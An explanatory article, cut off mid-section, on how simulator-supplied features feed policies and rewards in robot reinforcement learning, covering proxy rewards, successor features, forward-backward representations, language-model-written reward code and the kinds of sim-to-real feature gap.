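# Simulator-supplied features in reinforcement learning and how they can mismatch the real world

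## What a simulator supplies to a learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Much of this learning takes place in simulators, programs that imitate a physical environment. A simulated robot can run faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once, and its falls cause no damage. A simulator also supplies exact numbers describing each situation, such as positions, speeds and contact forces, which the physical world never does. Engineers design the agent to choose its actions using these numbers, and often use them to measure its success too. This causes problems when the trained system moves to the real world, where some of the numbers are noisy, some no longer mean the same thing, and some do not exist.

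### States, actions and rewards

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes the learning problem as a loop. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. The state describes the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The reward is a single number that scores the latest step. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, sometimes partly at random.

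Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a small example, a mobile robot that drives up to a docking station. The state is two numbers, the robot's position error $p$ (its distance from the dock, with a sign) and its velocity $v$. The action $a$ is an acceleration command. After an interval of $h$ seconds the new state is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + h v_t + \text{noise}, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + h a_t + \text{noise},$$

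and the reward for the step is minus a weighted sum of three squares: the new position error, the new velocity and the acceleration command. The designer picks the weights, all of them positive. With weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, for instance, the reward is

$$r = -(p_{t+1}^2 + v_{t+1}^2 + 0.1\, a_t^2).$$

Suppose the robot is 2 metres short of the dock ($p = -2$), rolls towards it at 0.5 metres per second and brakes slightly, with $a = -0.2$ and $h = 0.1$. Without noise, the next state is $p = -1.95$, $v = 0.48$. The reward is about −4.04. A robot at rest at the dock gets the maximum reward, 0.

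Always taking the action with the best immediate reward would often work badly, since the way to a good position may lead through bad ones. The agent's goal is therefore the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 90% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over possible futures. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and many algorithms learn an estimate of it alongside the policy or instead of one.

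So far the policy has had access to the state, but a real docking robot must infer its $p$ and $v$ from a camera and some wheel sensors, and a single camera frame doesn't show velocity. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how robots fare after training in simulation, therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the same states $S$, actions $A$, transition rule $T$, reward $R$ and discount $\gamma$ as before, plus a set of possible observations $Z$ and an observation model $O$ that links each state to what the sensors read. The agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, which it updates from past actions and observations. In practice the belief is often a compact list of numbers computed from sensor data. Lee describes the common shortcut of stacking the last few observations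 and actions, which can reveal motion but may still miss something relevant.

### What happens in one simulated step

A simulator does for a whole scene what the two docking equations do for one robot. It takes the stored state and the agent's action, works out the forces from motors, gravity, friction and contact, and integrates the equations of motion over a short interval to get the next state. To find contacts quickly, it tests simplified shapes, such as spheres and convex blocks, against each other instead of the detailed surfaces. It then computes what the robot's sensors would read in the new state, for example by tracing rays from a laser scanner to the nearest surface. Finally, it computes the reward and, if the episode is over, resets the scene to a starting position.

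At the end of the step, the simulator's memory holds the simulator state, which is everything it stores about the simulated world. Lee lists several parts of this state that a physical robot cannot measure directly: exact link velocities, contact forces, object positions, the shape of the terrain, and the parameters that generated the scene. The observation contains much less, only what the deployed system's own sensors would deliver. In a simulator, the engineer can use either one. A single line of code can give the agent an exact contact force that, in a real building, would require an expensive sensor or that no existing sensor could measure.

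### From state to features

The stored state is awkward to learn from directly because it can be very large and its length can change with the number of objects in the scene, while most learning methods need an input of fixed length. A feature map, written $\phi$, solves this by converting a state (or a state and an action) into a fixed-length list of numbers.

An early example is the highway simulator in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). The agent's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The feature map $\phi$ has 15 entries. Five indicate which lane or roadside the car is in. The other ten indicate the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths between −7 and +2, where zero means a collision. No entry records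 a car in a neighbouring lane, so two scenes that differ only in that car have the same $\phi$, and any reward computed from $\phi$ is the same for both.

"Base features" has no standard technical definition. The phrase goes back about twenty years in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward from examples of good behaviour. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues assume a "base feature space" from which they derive all other features, and they define the cost of an action as a function over that space. Their algorithm starts with the base features and adds nonlinear combinations of them where the existing features cannot explain a human's choice of path. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that someone must still engineer a relevant base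 set first.

From here on, "base features" means the fixed list of numbers, computed from a simulator's state, on which engineers build a policy, a value estimate or a reward. Ratliff and colleagues used the term more broadly, and the base features in their outdoor navigation tests did not come from a simulator. In one test they were a grey-scale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. In another they came from a vehicle's laser scanners and cameras, and included the estimated slope of the ground and the average colour of each patch. In both usages, base features are the bottom layer. Later stages can recombine them in any way, but cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the base features.

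### Three jobs for the same number

Any physics simulator can report the exact force between a robot's bumper and a wall. If the policy uses that force as an input, the deployed robot needs the value at every step, and without a force sensor in the bumper, that input is missing.

The force may instead be used only in training. Lee describes designs in which a critic, the part of the system that estimates values, receives the full simulator state, while the policy receives only the inputs the real robot will have. Engineers discard the critic after training, so it can use privileged information (simulator quantities that the deployed system will lack) and the bumper needs no force sensor.

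The force may instead be a term in the reward, as a penalty for each hard knock. A trained policy usually runs without computing any reward, so again the robot needs no sensor. But the penalty has shaped the robot's behaviour, so if it measured the wrong thing in simulation, the behaviour includes that mistake, and there is no missing input to reveal it. Aljalbout and colleagues note that some controllers plan with a model and need the reward signal while they run. For those controllers, a reward that relies on exact simulated collisions is a problem as soon as they run on a real robot.

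### Rewards as weighted sums

The simplest reward built on features is a weighted sum, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, in which each feature has one weight and the reward adds up the products. Abbeel and Ng show what this buys. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted reward, and since the weights are constants they can move outside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

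The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. If the reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same feature expectations get the same score whatever the weights are, even if an observer would find one of them alarming.

In their driving experiment, changing only the weights on the same 15 features was enough to produce different driving styles. One author drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of several styles, and the algorithm found weights under which a learned policy reproduced the style. For a "nice" driver who avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the weight on collisions was −0.077 and the weight on the right lane was +0.032. For a "nasty" driver who hits as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. The theory does not guarantee that such weights match what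 the driver had in mind, but the signs make sense.

The weighted sum is a convenience, and replacing it with a neural network removes only some of the restriction. Bobu and colleagues observe that choosing a finite set of features limits which rewards a system can learn, however flexible the function applied to those features.

### A delivery robot

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. A hospital wants a robot to carry medicines between wards. Engineers train it in a simulator that models the building's walls and furniture but no people. The hospital cares about three features, each counted per hour: deliveries, collisions with walls or furniture, and close passes to people. It weights them (1, −10, −0.5), so one collision cancels ten deliveries and two close passes cancel one delivery. The weighted sum is the true reward, the measure of success that the designers care about at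 deployment.

The simulator can compute deliveries and collisions, but it contains no people, so it cannot count close passes. The training reward therefore includes only deliveries and collisions, with weights of 1 and −10. A reward that stands in for the intended one in this way is called a proxy reward. Suppose training produces three candidate policies, each a different route, and the simulator's figures for deliveries and collisions are exactly right.

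| Route | Deliveries | Collisions | Close passes | Simulator score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 14 | 0.5 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

The first three columns of numbers are the feature expectations, given as plain hourly totals instead of discounted ones. For route B the simulator computes 12 − 0 = 12, while the true score is 12 − 0 − 6 = 6. Training on simulator scores therefore selects B, although the hospital would have preferred A, whose true score is three points an hour higher. The simulator still rules out C because it models the things C collides with.

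Leaving people out of a simulator altogether is perhaps only slightly cruder than usual practice. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators typically represent humans as simplified agents with predefined motion patterns and basic reactions to the robot. A simulator in which a nurse never steps backwards out of a doorway would also give wrong counts of close passes.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

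Aljalbout and colleagues keep two things apart that people often run together. The reality gap is a difference between environments, the simulated POMDP $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real one $\mathcal{M}_r$. They give formulas for its two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

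$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The dynamics gap is the average difference between the simulator's distribution of next states and the real one, taken over states and actions as they occur in the real world. Here $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The perception gap is the same kind of average for sensor readings.

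The performance gap concerns one particular policy. With $J$ for the policy's expected return in an environment, it is

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)|.$$

If $J$ is the hourly score, the delivery robot's performance gap is 1 on route A, 6 on route B and 7 on route C. A gap that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect the choice of policy, since taking five points off all three routes would not change their order. Here the gap is 5 points larger for B than for A, but B leads A by only 2 points in the simulator, so the order of A and B flips.

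Aljalbout and colleagues say that transfer from simulation to reality aims to minimize the performance gap between the two. They add that this does not require a perfect simulator, because a robust policy can work well in both environments despite their differences. Taken literally, this aim is too weak, because the policy must also score well. A robot that stays parked at its charger has a gap of zero, since it scores 0 in both the simulator and the hospital, provided nobody walks close to it.

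The two formulas for the reality gap also fit the delivery robot imperfectly. Both compare the simulator with the world at the same state $s$. A real state may include a nurse in the corridor, but this simulator cannot represent her, so someone has to decide which simulated state counts as the "same" one. Neither formula includes rewards. Aljalbout and colleagues treat rewards separately, as a matter of system design, and warn that a reward computed from data available only in simulation can differ from the reward in reality. The feature gap is the difference between the features a simulator supplies and those that are available or mean the same thing in the real world. It can affect the policy's inputs, the reward, or both. If the engineers added people to the simulator who walked exactly as real people do and showed up correctly on every sensor, both formulas would give zero, but route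 B would still score 12 as long as the reward depended only on deliveries and collisions.

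## How rewards and policies are built on fixed features

A goal is easier to specify when the list of base features is fixed. If the reward is a weighted sum of four features, only the four weights are unknown, and a person's answers to a few dozen questions may be enough to estimate them. An engineer can read the weights and notice one with the wrong sign. When the goal changes, much of the earlier training stays useful because the features stay the same.

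### Weights from human comparisons

People struggle to put a score on a robot's behaviour, and they struggle to demonstrate good behaviour on a robot with many joints. Picking the better of two runs is easier. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, show a person two simulated runs and ask which is preferable. They apply the feature map to a whole run $\xi$ instead of a single state, and assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. They chose the features by hand:

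| Simulated task | Features of a run |
|---|---|
| Driving | distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle, distance to other vehicles |
| Lunar lander | final heading angle, final distance to the landing pad, total rotation, path length, final vertical speed, flight duration |
| Mountain car | furthest reach forwards, furthest reach backwards, time to reach the flag |
| Swimmer | horizontal displacement, vertical displacement, total distance |
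| Ball tosser | maximum horizontal range, maximum altitude, total rotation, final distance to the closest basket |

If the person prefers run A to run B, then $w \cdot \Delta > 0$, where $\Delta = \phi(\xi_A) - \phi(\xi_B)$. People make mistakes, so the method treats the answer as evidence and not as proof. It assumes that the person picks A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \Delta}},$$

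which is 50% when the two runs are equally good and 88% when $w \cdot \Delta = 2$. The algorithm keeps 1,000 candidate weight vectors, updates their distribution after each answer, and looks for pairs of runs where either answer would eliminate many candidates. Searching for the single best next question took 79 seconds in the driving task and 189 seconds in the swimmer task. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore select ten varied questions at a time from a large pool of pre-computed runs, which cuts the time to about five seconds per question or less.

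Ten participants then answered 150 questions for the driving and ball-tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving, and about 100 were enough for tossing. Most people ended up with similar driving weights, with two exceptions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other saw some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed, so even in simulation, that person's idea of a collision differed from the feature's definition.

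The tossing task had two baskets, and people disagreed about which one they wanted. The feature list includes the distance to the closest basket but not which basket it is. The learned weights could therefore reflect the preference only through another feature, presumably the range of the throw. This works only when the baskets are at different distances, not side by side.

Bıyık and Sadigh also tested the method without people. They drew a "true" weight vector at random, had a program answer according to it, and measured how closely the learned weights matched its direction. This is a fair test of whether the method finds the right weights, but it can't detect a missing feature, because the program's answers depend only on the listed features. They write that they hope to replace the hand-made features with learned ones.

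### Scoring old policies with new weights

Abbeel and Ng's identity, that a policy's value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, holds for the average over starting states. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same step at every state and action. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. If the reward at every step is $\phi_t \cdot w$, then

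$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_t \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_{t+1} \cdot w + \dots\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \phi_{t+k}\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ holds the successor features, the discounted total of each feature that the policy will collect from this point on. It obeys the recursion

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_t + \gamma\, \psi^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\big],$$

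where $s'$ is the next state. Ordinary values obey the same recursion with the reward in place of $\phi_t$, so any standard method for learning values can learn $\psi$ as well.

Because the weights enter only in the last multiplication, an engineer can evaluate an old policy under a new reward by multiplying its stored $\psi$ by the new $w$. The agent can also combine several stored policies through generalised policy improvement. In each state, it computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that if each value estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the combined policy's value in any state is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the best stored policy. The combined policy can outperform all the stored ones when different policies are best in different states.

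They also bound how far the combined policy falls short of the best possible policy for the new weights:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big).$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, and $w_j$ is the set of weights for which stored policy $j$ is optimal. The closer the new goal is to an old one, the smaller the possible loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front is 200, so the guarantee is weak unless the weights are nearly the same.

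The method did much better in tests than the bound guarantees. In one simulated test, an agent crossed four rooms and collected objects of three classes, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Successor features more than doubled the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies. In another test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 target positions and also did well on 8 others. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the 8 tasks it hadn't trained on were new weights on features it already had.

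Barreto and colleagues call the linear form "not restrictive" because a designer can always make the reward itself one of the features. This requires knowing the reward before training. After training, the features are fixed, and $\psi$ cannot give exact values for a new reward that is not a weighted sum of them. If the closest weighted sum is off by up to $\delta$ at each step, the computed value can be off by as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

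Averages also hide how events cluster. Suppose two delivery robots both average 0.5 collisions per hour, but one hits something every other hour while the other has ten collisions in a single hour and then none for nineteen hours. A hospital that withdraws any robot after its third collision within an hour would withdraw only the second, but the average doesn't distinguish them. The engineers could add "third collision this hour" as a feature, but they would have to run every stored policy again to measure its average for each one.

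Stored successor features, $\psi$, summarise what a policy does under the simulator's dynamics. If the floor in a real building is more slippery than the simulated one, $\psi$ is wrong there even when the weights are perfect.

### Turning a reward into a policy index

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, do not need a hand-made feature list. The method learns a compact description of states and a family of policies $\pi_z$ from simulated experience, where $z$ is a vector of, say, 256 numbers and each value gives a different behaviour.

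Suppose an engineer knew how often a policy would visit each future state $s'$, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up would then give the value of the policy for any reward at all. A table of visits would be far too large, so the method approximates it as a product of two learned functions:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\, \rho(s').$$

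Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, $B$ condenses a state into a short vector, and $F$ summarises where the policy goes next. Putting this into the sum gives

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[B(s')\, r(s')\big].$$

Training adjusts each policy $\pi_z$ to choose actions that make $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$ large. If the engineer sets $z = \mathbb{E}[B(s)\,r(s)]$, this quantity approximates the action's value under the reward $r$, so $\pi_z$ is already trained for that reward. In practice, the engineer estimates $z$ by averaging $B(s)\,r(s)$ over a large sample of stored simulator states.

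In a toy case, $B$ has two entries and the data contain three equally common states: standing with $B = (1, 0)$, walking with $(1, 1)$ and lying down with $(-1, 0)$. A reward of 1 for walking and 0 otherwise gives $z \approx (0.33, 0.33)$. If standing also earns 1, $z$ becomes $(0.67, 0.33)$. The entries of a real $B$ don't have such readable meanings, so it lacks one advantage of hand-made features.

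Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *BFM-Zero* to control the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their simulator supplies 463 privileged numbers, including the body's height above the ground and the positions and velocities of its parts. The robot itself measures 64 numbers: joint positions and velocities, the body's rotation rate and the direction of gravity. Value estimates use both sets of numbers during training, while the policy receives only the measured numbers, their recent history and $z$. An engineer can therefore write a reward such as "pelvis above 60 centimetres, velocity zero", compute the 256 numbers in $z$ from simulated states, and send them to a robot that measures neither pelvis height nor pelvis velocity directly.

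This lowers performance even in simulation. Li and colleagues compared the deployable system with an idealised one that received all the privileged information and trained with fixed physics. Averaged over 24 reward tasks, the deployable system scored 221.9 out of a possible 500, about 26% below the idealised system's 299.3. The drop was 2% when the robot had to follow a recorded motion and 11% when it had to reach a pose. The deployable system also trained and ran with randomly varied masses and friction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing privileged information.

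The same reward function can also lead to different behaviour depending on which stored simulated states the engineer averages over. Li and colleagues found that repeating the calculation with a different random sample could produce a different policy, and a few of the resulting policies for standing still did very badly. States from recorded human motions gave better policies for ordinary walking, while states from the agent's own simulated practice gave better ones for turning and crouching. The average reward score also varied with the length of the vector, rising from 214 with 32 entries to 307 with 512, then falling to 252 with 1,024.

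On the real robot, Li and colleagues demonstrated reward tasks such as sitting, crouching, walking at a commanded velocity and raising the arms. They also combined rewards to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. They report these trials qualitatively, and their real-world measurements are for following recorded motions. The average error over six motions was 1.14, against 0.80 in the simulator with randomised physics, an increase of about 42%. They describe the gap as only 0.0117 radians per joint, apparently by dividing the difference by the 29 joints. Because the error measure is the square root of a sum of squares, dividing by the square root of 29 would be more natural, which gives about 0.06.

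They also found that removing penalties from the reward, such as those on jerky actions and slipping feet, left the simulator scores about the same, and some of them improved. On the real robot, removing the penalties caused severe instability.

*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a G1 that uses a depth camera to walk over stairs, slopes and blocks. The function $B$ receives the state of the body but no information about the terrain, which the policy gets from the camera. A reward for walking forwards therefore gives the same $z$ on flat ground and on stairs, and the policy determines where to place the feet. This avoids the need to collect human demonstrations for every kind of terrain. However, the reward cannot depend on the terrain, so an engineer could not use one to keep the robot off the stairs.

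The index also lost some information that Wang and colleagues needed. Some robots drifted off course or stepped in place in front of an obstacle, so the team added separate commands for heading and velocity. In simulation, removing the heading command raised the average heading error on the training motions from 6.9 to 19.3 degrees. After pushes of 50 to 200 newtons, the full system recovered in 41% of trials on the training motions and 61% on new ones. An earlier forward-backward system without a camera recovered in 3% and 17%. All of these trials tested motion-following. Wang and colleagues show one reward task on the real robot, with a reward for forward speed and pelvis height on stair-like terrain, but the main text gives no success rate.

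### Reward code from a language model

A reward can be any program that reads the simulator's variables, not just a weighted sum or an average, and since 2023 researchers have had language models write such programs. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines its state and action variables. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. For each one, the system trained a policy from scratch and scored it with a fixed measure of success. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward function, with a text summary of how each term had changed during training, and prompted it for 16 improved versions. Five rounds in each of five independent runs produced 400 reward functions per task.

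Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. They also report performance at or above the human level on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another. Those add up to 24 of 29, so the 83% appears to count ties as wins. The measure of success was itself a function of the simulator, and nobody ran the policies on a robot in this study.

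One of the printed examples is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. It uses the object's exact orientation, position and spin, and the positions of the fingertips. The reward is 0.5 times a rotation term, plus 0.3 times a distance term, minus 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". That penalty is zero below a spin of 0.5 and equals $e^{-5(\text{spin} - 0.5)}$ above it, so it is 0.61 at a spin of 0.6 and 0.007 at 1.5. The code therefore penalises moderate turning and barely penalises fast spinning, the opposite of what the name suggests. An advantage of writing rewards in code is that anyone who reads the function can find this, but the automatic search only checks whether the score goes up.

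Selecting reward functions by simulator score causes more trouble when the policy has to run on hardware. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a simulated robot can often score higher by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends to favour reward functions without safety terms. DrEureka therefore prompts the language model for terms that encourage smooth and stable movement. It then tests the resulting policy under altered physics, changing one parameter at a time, to find the range of each in which the policy still works. The language model uses these ranges to decide how widely to vary the physics in a final round of training.

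This version ran on real robots. A four-legged Unitree Go1 walked 34% faster and 20% further than with a human-designed reward and settings, and another policy kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes. On a robot hand, the best of several policies completed nearly 300% more rotations of a cube than the human-designed policy. Ma and colleagues explain that they couldn't choose among the final policies in simulation because each had trained under different physics, so they tried all of them on the hardware and report both the best and the average.

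Later work has mostly changed the search method and the kind of task. *RHO* (2026) cites two successors from 2025: Text2Touch, which applies model-written rewards to handling objects by touch, and REvolve, which adds human feedback to the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search for a reward function as a tree. The number of training runs required remains an obstacle. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these runs by calling the language model after every trial, but its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

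Eureka's results came from an early version of GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to how well a current model writes rewards. The input to these methods has changed less. In a prompt from *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the model has to write a function that measures progress on a task. The prompt lists the exact positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, and defines success as the object being within 0.07 of the target. Even a model that programs better would have no variable for whatever the simulator leaves out.

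### What new weights can and cannot change

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to researchers' tendency to design a reward in whatever simulator is available instead of measuring the real setting. The reward then fails to cover cases that occur in the real setting. The hospital's delivery robot has this problem because its simulator contains no people.

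Suppose the hospital pads its furniture and decides that a collision now costs 2 deliveries instead of 10. The engineers already have the feature expectations of the three routes, so they can compute the new scores without any training:

| Route | Deliveries | Collisions | Score at weight −10 | Score at weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 14 | 0.5 | 9 | 13 |

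Route C overtakes A once the collision weight rises above −8 and overtakes B above −4, so at −2 it ranks first. Fixed features handle this change of goal well, since updating the ranking takes only a few multiplications. But when close passes to people are included at −0.5 each, C's true score under the new weights is 14 − 1 − 7 = 6, while A's is still 9.

As long as deliveries have a positive weight, no adjustment of the two weights can put A first. With weight $w_1$ on deliveries and $w_2$ on collisions, A scores $10w_1$ and B scores $12w_1$, because neither route has any collisions. Guarding against the worst case over many possible weights would not help, since B beats A under every weighting that values deliveries. A neural network or a program that computes the reward from these two totals would not help either, as long as more deliveries with no collisions means a higher reward. A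 third feature that counts close passes would solve the problem, because any weight below −0.2 on it would put A ahead of B. But the engineers would first have to add people to the simulator and run all three routes again.

Asking people for comparisons could make things worse. Suppose nurses who know the building correctly rank the routes A, B, C. The learning method can explain their answers only through deliveries and collisions. Preferring A to B means that $-2w_1 > 0$, so the method infers a negative weight on deliveries. With weights of −0.5 on both features, A scores −5, B −6 and C −7.25, which matches the nurses' ranking. But a robot trained on that reward would stay parked at its charger, because zero deliveries and zero collisions score 0, which is higher than all three routes. An engineer who looked at the weights would at least see that something had gone wrong.

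## How simulated features differ from real ones, and how the difference is narrowed

Even with people added to the hospital robot's simulator, the simulated count of close passes could differ from the count in the real hospital, for instance because the robot's camera misses some of the real people. Such gaps between simulated and real features come in five kinds.

### Five kinds of feature gap

Real robots have no sensors for some of the features a simulator supplies. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained walking policies for legged robots on 48 numbers that the robots can measure or estimate. During training, the critic also received 305 numbers from the simulator, including the friction of the ground, which feet were touching it, and a map of terrain height over a 2 by 3 metre area.

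Other features are available on the robot but are noisy or late. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a depth camera's error depends on distance and that its readings drop out at the edges of objects, while many simulators only add random noise of a fixed size. A late reading, even an accurate one, gives the robot's position from a moment earlier.

A feature's usual range can also differ between the simulator and the real robot. The robot in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) has accelerometers on its feet. These have a maximum reading, but simulated acceleration has no limit, so a hard footfall in the simulator can produce values above that maximum. The developers therefore capped the simulated readings at the real sensors' limit.

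The same robot's measured joint velocity differs from the simulator's. The low-cost motors don't report velocity, so software subtracts the previous joint position from the current one and divides by the time between them. This gives the average velocity over the interval, while the simulator gives the velocity at the current instant. If a joint is speeding up at 20 radians per second squared and readings come every 0.02 seconds, the computed velocity is 0.2 radians per second too low. The developers solved this by doing the same calculation in the simulator and giving the policy the result instead of the exact velocity.

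Finally, the simulator may compute a feature wrongly. One example comes from the "ant", a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo that is commonly used to test learning algorithms. In older versions of the test, the robot's observation has 27 positions and velocities followed by 84 contact-force entries, six for each of 14 bodies. The Farama Foundation's reference page, *Ant*, mentions reports that the contact forces are always zero when version 3 or earlier is used with releases of the mujoco-py software above 2.0. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, GitHub user JamesKCS (2022) reports that all 84 entries stayed at zero over 10 million steps of random actions. Six of them are zero by design because they belong to the fixed world and not to the robot, and the maintainers removed those six in version 5. The other 78 should have changed whenever a foot hit the ground.

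A neural network's weights on an input that is always zero get no training signal, so they stay near their random starting values. If someone later runs the policy in a version that computes the forces correctly, those random weights begin to affect how the ant moves. The effect on the reward is much smaller, because the ant earns 1 point per step for staying healthy and the penalty for contact forces cannot exceed 0.039 points per step in the documented settings.

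### Where the differences come from

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform, and friction varies with speed. To save computing time, many simulators treat a contact as a stiff spring between two rigid bodies. The engineer has to choose the spring's stiffness $k$, which affects the contact force. When a robot of mass $m$ hits such a spring at speed $v$, the peak force without damping is $v\sqrt{km}$. For a 40-kilogram delivery robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, that is about 316 newtons with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and about 632 newtons with a stiffness of 40,000. If the reward penalises knocks above 500 newtons, the robot is penalised for this collision only in the simulator with the stiffer spring.

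Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real sensor errors are often correlated over time, while simulated errors are often independent from one reading to the next. A policy can average out independent errors, since the average of 100 readings has a tenth of the random error of one. If a real sensor has drifted by 3 centimetres, all 100 readings share that error and averaging doesn't remove it.

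In real systems, delays build up from the sensor to the motor. Cameras take time to process an image, messages between components can arrive late or get lost, and motors need time to build up force. Da and colleagues note that most simulators carry out an action the moment the policy chooses it.

Suppose a policy has learned to brake when its distance reading falls to 0.5 metres. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 0.45 metres to stop if it slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, so in the simulator, where readings have no delay, it stops 5 centimetres short of the wall. The real robot's readings are 0.1 seconds old, and it travels 0.15 metres in that time. It therefore starts braking only 0.35 metres from the wall and hits it at about 0.7 metres per second.

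Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could also exploit wrong assumptions about how simulated humans behave. If every simulated nurse steps aside when the robot comes within a metre, the count of passes closer than half a metre is zero on every route. The engineers have added the missing feature, but it is as uninformative as the ant's contact forces.

### Several remedies on one robot

Most studies test one remedy on one robot, which makes remedies hard to compare. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) is an exception. The experiments used a small two-legged robot called NAO and a deliberately crude simulator, which modelled the robot as a point with a position and a velocity, moving on a flat surface. The real robot had to walk through a maze without touching the walls and, in a separate task, kick a ball into a goal within 30 seconds.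 The table shows average success over three training runs, with 20 trials each.

| Method | Maze | Ball-kicking |
|---|---|---|
| Train in the simulator and deploy directly | 27% | 7% |
| Randomise the robot's actions in training | 33% | 12% |
| Randomise many parameters (COMPASS) | 50% | 40% |
| Train in the simulator, then fine-tune on real data | 31% | 8% |
| Train on real data only | 17% | 5% |
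| Correct the simulator with real data (NAS) | 53% | 37% |
| Correct the simulator and align the features (ASTRA) | 73% | 56% |

ASTRA is Deng and colleagues' own method. Small differences in the table mean little. In the maze, for example, the success rate with randomised actions had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across the three training runs, so the improvement from 27% to 33% could easily be chance.

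### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation replaces the one simulator with many. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for parameters such as mass, friction and sensor offsets, which together form a vector $\xi$, from ranges that the engineer has chosen. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines the goal as the policy with the highest average value over these draws:

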